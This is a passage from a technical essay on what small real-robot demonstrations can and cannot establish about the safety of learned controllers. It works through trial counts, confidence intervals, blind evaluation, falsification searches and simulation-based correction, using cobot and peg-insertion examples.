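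Until standards for learned components are available, manufacturers have to justify their designs case by case. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing shortly before the final text, advised them to base risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to also consider the state of science and technology. For a cobot, that would include published work on stopping filters, so a manufacturer would find it hard to defend letting a diffusion policy move an arm beside people without such a filter.

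## What a small demonstration establishes

The failure rates in the safety standards are far too low to observe in a laboratory, yet most published evidence about learned controllers consists of a few dozen runs on a real robot. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives 20 to 30 real runs as the usual basis for comparing manipulation policies. So few runs can answer some questions conclusively, but they cannot show that a robot very rarely injures people.

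### Ninety insertions without a failure

Geiger and colleagues tested their diffusion-based stiffness controller by having a KUKA arm push 3D-printed pegs into matching holes. The clearance was 0.14 mm for the square peg and 0.20 mm for the round and star-shaped pegs. For each peg, the researchers guided the arm by hand to three poses and computed a smooth path between them. This path did not line up the square and star-shaped pegs with their holes, so contact forces had to turn the peg while the arm pressed. The controller had no camera and no information about the hole's shape or position. A trial succeeded if the peg went all the way in.

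| Controller (successes in 30 trials) | Round | Square | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-based stiffness | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Same directional rule, without the network | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, high (800 N/m) | 30 | 4 | 0 |
| Fixed, medium (400 N/m) | 30 | 13 | 5 |
| Fixed, low (200 N/m) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed, best hand-tuned settings | 30 | 26 | 21 |

An experienced programmer tried 15 combinations to find the hand-tuned settings, which are stiff along the insertion direction and softer sideways.

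The network's advantage over a high fixed stiffness is too large to be chance. Its advantage over the hand-tuned settings is also clear for the star peg. If both controllers were equally good, all nine failures would occur with the same controller only about 0.2% of the time. For the square peg, all four failures would occur with the same controller about 11% of the time, so the trials do not show that the network beats careful hand-tuning there.

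The trials also show what the network contributes. The variant without it applied the same rule for treating directions differently, but used the programmed path instead of the network's reconstruction, and it never inserted a square or star peg. The network's training data contained no peg insertions, only recordings of the robot crossing obstacles and moving the arms of eight healthy adults. The network therefore did transfer to a new task, at least for this arm and this baseline stiffness. Geiger and colleagues say that studies across more tasks and environments are needed to establish how general the method is.

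The trials are too few to establish high reliability. By the zero-failure formula, 30 successes in 30 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Pooling all 90 trials lowers the limit to 3.3%, provided the robot handles the three pegs equally often. The average insertion took 10 to 12 seconds, so the 90 successes add up to about 17 minutes of motion, whereas demonstrating performance level d by testing would take 3 million failure-free hours. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 insertions fail would take 2,995 runs without a failure. At 11 seconds each, that is about nine hours of motion plus the time to reset the peg, which is feasible in a laboratory.

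Even those 2,995 runs would not measure harm to a person, because, as in the charger trials, a run that pinched a finger could still count as a success. During one star-peg insertion, the sensor registered moments of up to 10 N·m, equivalent to a 100 N force acting at a distance of 10 cm. That load may injure a finger even though a plastic peg can withstand it.

### Differences that 30 runs can show

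Comparisons between controllers need statistics too, because both rates are uncertain. In the block-sorting experiment of Römer and colleagues, each controller had 30 runs:

| Controller | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS filter | 24 | 80% | 61–92% |
| No filter | 23 | 77% | 58–90% |
| Barrier-function filter | 13 | 43% | 25–63% |

The interval contains every true success rate that gives at least a 2.5% chance of a count this high or higher and at least a 2.5% chance of a count this low or lower.

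PACS succeeds more often than the barrier filter in this setting, but the size of its advantage is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 56 percentage points. For PACS compared with no filter, the interval runs from 17 fewer successes per 100 runs to 24 more. Reliably distinguishing a true success rate of 80% from one of 77% would take about 2,900 runs per condition.

Römer and colleagues hypothesised that PACS would keep task success within five points of the unfiltered policy, and on average it did in their experiments. Pooling all four combinations of task and policy gives 120 runs with the filter and 120 without. The interval for the difference is about −9 to +11 points, so a loss of more than five points remains possible.

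The variable-stiffness policy VIDP had 20 runs per task:

| Task | VIDP | Fixed 1,200 N/m | Fixed 400 N/m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 16 (56–94%) | 16 (56–94%) | 3 (3–38%) |
| Belt around a pulley | 14 (46–88%) | 7 (15–59%) | 8 (19–64%) |
| Cable routing | 15 (51–91%) | 0 (0–17%) | 12 (36–81%) |
| All 60 runs | 45 (62–85%) | 23 (26–52%) | 23 (26–52%) |

VIDP does not clearly beat the better of the two fixed settings on any single task. They tie on the peg, and the gaps on the pulley and the cable are small enough to be chance. But the better fixed setting differs from task to task, and over all 60 runs VIDP clearly beats either one. This supports the claim Khalil and colleagues most need, that one policy with variable stiffness can do a mix of jobs that no single stiffness in the test handled well.

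Their force measurements have a different weakness, because they cover only successful runs. For the stiff controller on the pulley, that means 7 of 20 runs. Khalil and colleagues report that this controller failed when excessive force jammed the peg or made the belt slip, so the comparison omits some of the runs that would matter most for the safety of someone whose hand was in the way. The stiff controller never succeeded at cable routing, and the comparison of tracking errors leaves it out.

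### Blind trials and matched layouts

More runs reduce chance errors but not bias. An operator who knows which policy is the new one may set up its blocks more carefully or give it longer to finish. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute's large behavior model team guarded against this by running real-world trials blind and in random order, with controlled starting conditions. A large behavior model is a robot policy pretrained on many tasks, in this case a diffusion policy trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. The team compared such models with policies trained on a single task in 1,800 real-world trials, with 50 runs for each combination of task, policy and condition, and normally 200 for each in simulation.

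Averaged over tasks, the pretrained models did better after fine-tuning than the single-task policies. Results for individual tasks were less clear. On tasks from the pretraining data, under familiar conditions, the improvement was statistically significant in 2 of 3 real tasks and 3 of 16 simulated ones. Under changed conditions, it was significant in 2 of 5 real tasks and 10 of 16 simulated ones. When true success rates are near 50%, a comparison with 50 runs per policy can reliably detect a difference of about 28 points, and one with 200 runs per policy a difference of about 14, before any correction for testing many tasks. Even an evaluation of this size can therefore miss a ten-point difference on a single task.

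Counting runs can also exaggerate the evidence. In *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), five policies each ran three times on 28 layouts, for a total of 420 trials. Three runs on the same layout are not independent, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals by resampling layouts instead of runs. The operator saw only an anonymous label for each policy and restored every layout from a photograph. Before scoring, the researchers excluded five other layouts that they could not reproduce reliably. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer, but a robot at work has to deal with such layouts too.

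Researchers are also tempted to stop as soon as a result looks significant. Suppose two policies are equally good, and researchers test for a difference after every ten pairs of runs, up to 100 pairs. If they use the usual 5% threshold each time, they have about a 19% chance of wrongly declaring a winner. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that lets researchers stop at any time without raising the error rate. The test needed up to 70% fewer runs than a fixed batch.

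That test also distinguishes between policies faster when it measures graded progress instead of pass or fail. In VIDP's cable task, the stiff controller never succeeded, but it got past the first hook in 75% of runs and the second in 65%. A pass-or-fail score leaves out this partial progress.

Many papers give too little information for any of these calculations. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 methods for robot hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials were used to calculate a success rate. The criteria for success also differ. One paper requires the robot to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. A third measures error when the policy itself signals that it has finished.

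### Why more runs of the same kind are not enough

*AutoEval* (2025) removes much of the labour from testing by running policies on real arms around the clock, resetting the scene automatically and using a learned classifier to detect success. A system like this could collect thousands of runs. But Wan and colleagues note that its classifier checks the state at the end of each run, so it would not detect an earlier collision. Collecting more runs would also leave in place anything unrepresentative about the first thirty.

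Römer and colleagues' sorting robot succeeded in 93% of runs, with or without the planner, when it worked alone and the blocks always started in the same positions. With random positions and a person at the table, the unfiltered policy succeeded in 77%. They attribute the difference to both changes. Repeating the easier version 3,000 times would measure its success rate very precisely, but wouldn't show how often the robot succeeds under the harder conditions.

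Human movement is harder to vary in an experiment than blocks are. Römer and colleagues tried different movement patterns and speeds, but a participant calmly taking green blocks does not represent a worker who drops one and lunges after it. The researchers also can't stage the most dangerous movements with a real person.

Success rates also depend on the choice of tasks, and the Toyota team warns that absolute rates shift easily with task difficulty. The team made its own tasks difficult on purpose, aiming for success rates around 50%, because differences between policies show up best there. Researchers can also choose tasks on which a policy does well. Römer and colleagues tested SmolVLA only on the handover because it did poorly on the other two tasks. This is a reasonable way to study a filter, but it means the 80% average describes policies that could already do their tasks.

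A small demonstration is also likely to miss failures that occur only under rare combinations of conditions. Suppose lighting, clothing, payload, the person's position and the timing of a reach each have five levels. There are 3,125 combinations, and 30 runs cover less than 1% of them. If the robot fails only when three of these factors are each at one particular level, 1 random run in 125 fails on average, and 30 random runs have a 79% chance of missing the problem.

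Finally, once a policy is changed, earlier trials are at best indirect evidence about it. The Toyota team found a data-normalisation error in its pretraining only after finishing the evaluations. Correcting it would produce a different policy, which the 1,800 trials did not test. Retraining can change a policy even with the same data and settings, because training is partly random. The team notes that its statistics describe individual trained models and do not capture this variation.

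### Searching for failures

Falsification is the search for a single violating run. It chooses the next scenario using the scores of earlier runs, so each run needs a graded score, such as the Signal Temporal Logic score described earlier.

Suppose a tool must keep a minimum distance from a hand. Its margin above that distance, in centimetres, depends on the time t at which the hand enters, between 0 and 2 seconds, and on the payload m, between 0 and 2 kg:

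margin = 20·|t − 0.7| + 4·(2 − m) − 1.

The robot violates the limit only if the payload is close to 2 kg and the hand enters within 0.05 seconds of the worst moment. About 1 random scenario in 320 qualifies, so 30 random runs miss it 91% of the time. A search could proceed like this:

| Run | Hand enters (s) | Payload (kg) | Margin (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 13 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9 |
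| 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −1 |

A real search would need more runs because it also tries wrong directions, though probably still far fewer than 320. Pass-or-fail results would not have shown which direction to search, because the first five runs all pass. The search can also get stuck if the margin has several low points, so practical methods restart from different scenarios or fit a statistical model to the scores.

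An adversarial input is one that someone constructs to make a network fail. For a camera-based policy, a search for such inputs might vary the lighting, the colour of a sleeve, the pattern on the table or the wording of an instruction. Wan and colleagues describe VeoEval, which runs policies in a video-generating simulator under ordinary, unfamiliar and deliberately adversarial conditions. They also describe a method that pits a virtual adversary against a robot's fallback motion in a physics simulator. This is a natural way to test the stop that a safety filter relies on.

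*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports the largest directed test on real robots among these studies, with 2,331 runs on three tasks. Its method fits a probabilistic model of how performance depends on factors such as object position and camera viewpoint, then uses the model to choose the conditions likely to be most informative. This identified failure-prone regions systematically and typically needed at least 20 to 40% fewer runs than random testing. According to the paper, the narrow test suites commonly used can miss critical failures. The reduction in runs is useful but modest, partly because the aim was to map performance across all conditions, not just to find one failure. The advantage over random testing can be much larger for very rare events, as when a single reachable-set computation identified the danger in Nath and colleagues'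 quadcopter plan.

Average scores can hide failures that are not rare. The four reinforcement-learning controllers that Curcio and colleagues trained for the cart all reached similar average scores, yet they violated limits in 2.6 to 13.7% of scenarios, even within the small starting region. Their worst runs scored between 8 and 11, while the worst run of the controller trained on counterexamples scored 453. The controller with the lowest violation rate of the four would have a 46% chance of completing a 30-run demonstration without a violation.

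Because the search favours dangerous scenarios, the fraction of its test runs that fail is not the failure rate in real work. Importance sampling can correct for this if the real frequencies are known. If a type of scenario makes up 0.3% of real work but 50% of the test runs, each failure in it counts as 0.006 of a failure. For a cobot, this correction requires knowing how often people reach in at the worst moment. A search that finds no failures may have varied the wrong factors.

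### Simulation as a multiplier

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight and include collisions that nobody could stage with a real person. Their value as evidence depends on how well they predict the results of real trials.

The simplest way to combine simulated and real runs is to test some layouts both ways and use the difference in success rate to correct the simulated rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 30 paired runs, the simulated robot succeeds 27 times and the real robot succeeds 24 times, always on layouts where the simulated robot also succeeded. The real robot's success rate is 10 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 80%. Its standard error is about 5.6 points, compared with 7.3 for the 30 real runs alone. Without simulation, it would take about 52 real runs to get the same standard error.

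If the simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, the same correction would raise the standard error to about 9 points, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator. With the best weighting and unlimited simulation, the share of real runs saved equals the square of the correlation between the two outcomes, so a correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* uses many simulated runs and a few real ones to derive bounds on real performance that hold for a finite number of runs.

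When failures are rare, a simulator barely reduces the number of real runs needed. A real failure either also happens in the simulator or happens where the simulator predicts success. A million simulated runs can show that the first kind is rare, but only paired runs, each done both in simulation and on the real robot, can limit the rate of the second. If simulation and reality agree in all 30 pairs, the zero-failure formula still gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the rate of disagreement. Lowering that bound below 0.1% takes 2,995 pairs, which is as many real runs as would be needed without a simulator.

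The Toyota team expected its policies to do better in simulation, where there is less uncertainty, but on two tasks every policy did better on the real robot. For turning a mug upright, one likely cause was that the simulator stopped runs before the robot had finished. The team has not explained the other case, placing a kiwi fruit in the middle of a table. Wan and colleagues warn that learned video simulators can err in the other direction, showing success where the real robot would have failed. A falsification search can converge on simulator errors and find flaws in the simulator instead of the policy, so engineers should reproduce important failures on the robot where that is safe.

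Contact is the weakest part of the simulation and the most important part for power and force limiting. Many simulators let touching bodies overlap slightly and compute the contact force from the overlap. Abuelsamen points out that the depth of this overlap depends on the compliance chosen for the simulation. If a simulated hand has the wrong compliance, the force on it will be wrong even if the robot arm moves realistically. Geiger and colleagues consider current physics simulators too inaccurate to tune an impedance controller entirely offline.

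### What demonstrations do well

A small sample can provide strong evidence that something is common, but only weak evidence that it is rare. In Römer and colleagues' experiments, all 30 unfiltered runs of each task violated the safety constraint at some point. Swapping failures and successes in the zero-failure formula shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 90.5% of such runs violate the constraint. Thirty runs per task are therefore enough to conclude that these policies need a filter.

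A single success can be enough to show that something is feasible. Before the peg trials, it was unclear whether a network trained on obstacles and arm movements could set the stiffness for a star-shaped peg. A proof about a simplified model could not have answered this, because the answer depends on friction, printing errors and sensor noise, which the model would leave out.

Demonstrations also expose wrong models, as the fan test did with the linear model behind Curcio and colleagues' certified quadrotor controller. One such run is more informative than any number of successful simulations that use the same wrong model.

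The most useful trials for safety are probably those that test a proof's assumptions directly. Geiger and colleagues shifted the programmed path sideways and found that insertion still worked with offsets of up to about 3 mm for the round and square pegs, but only about 1 mm for the star. These few trials near the limit give more information about the margin for positioning errors than another 30 with no offset would.

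An engineer can test a stopping filter in the same way, with no one near the arm. Suppose the filter's proof assumes that the arm stays within 1 cm of its planned path while braking. The engineer loads the heaviest permitted part, brakes from full speed and measures the deviation. A deviation of 1.4 cm shows that the assumption is false, whatever the policy's success rate. If 30 independent stops all stay within 0.8 cm, the chance that the next stop deviates more than any of them is at most 1 in 31. The proof needs a bound that always holds, so the engineer still has to show from the arm's mechanics that the remaining 0.2 cm margin is enough.
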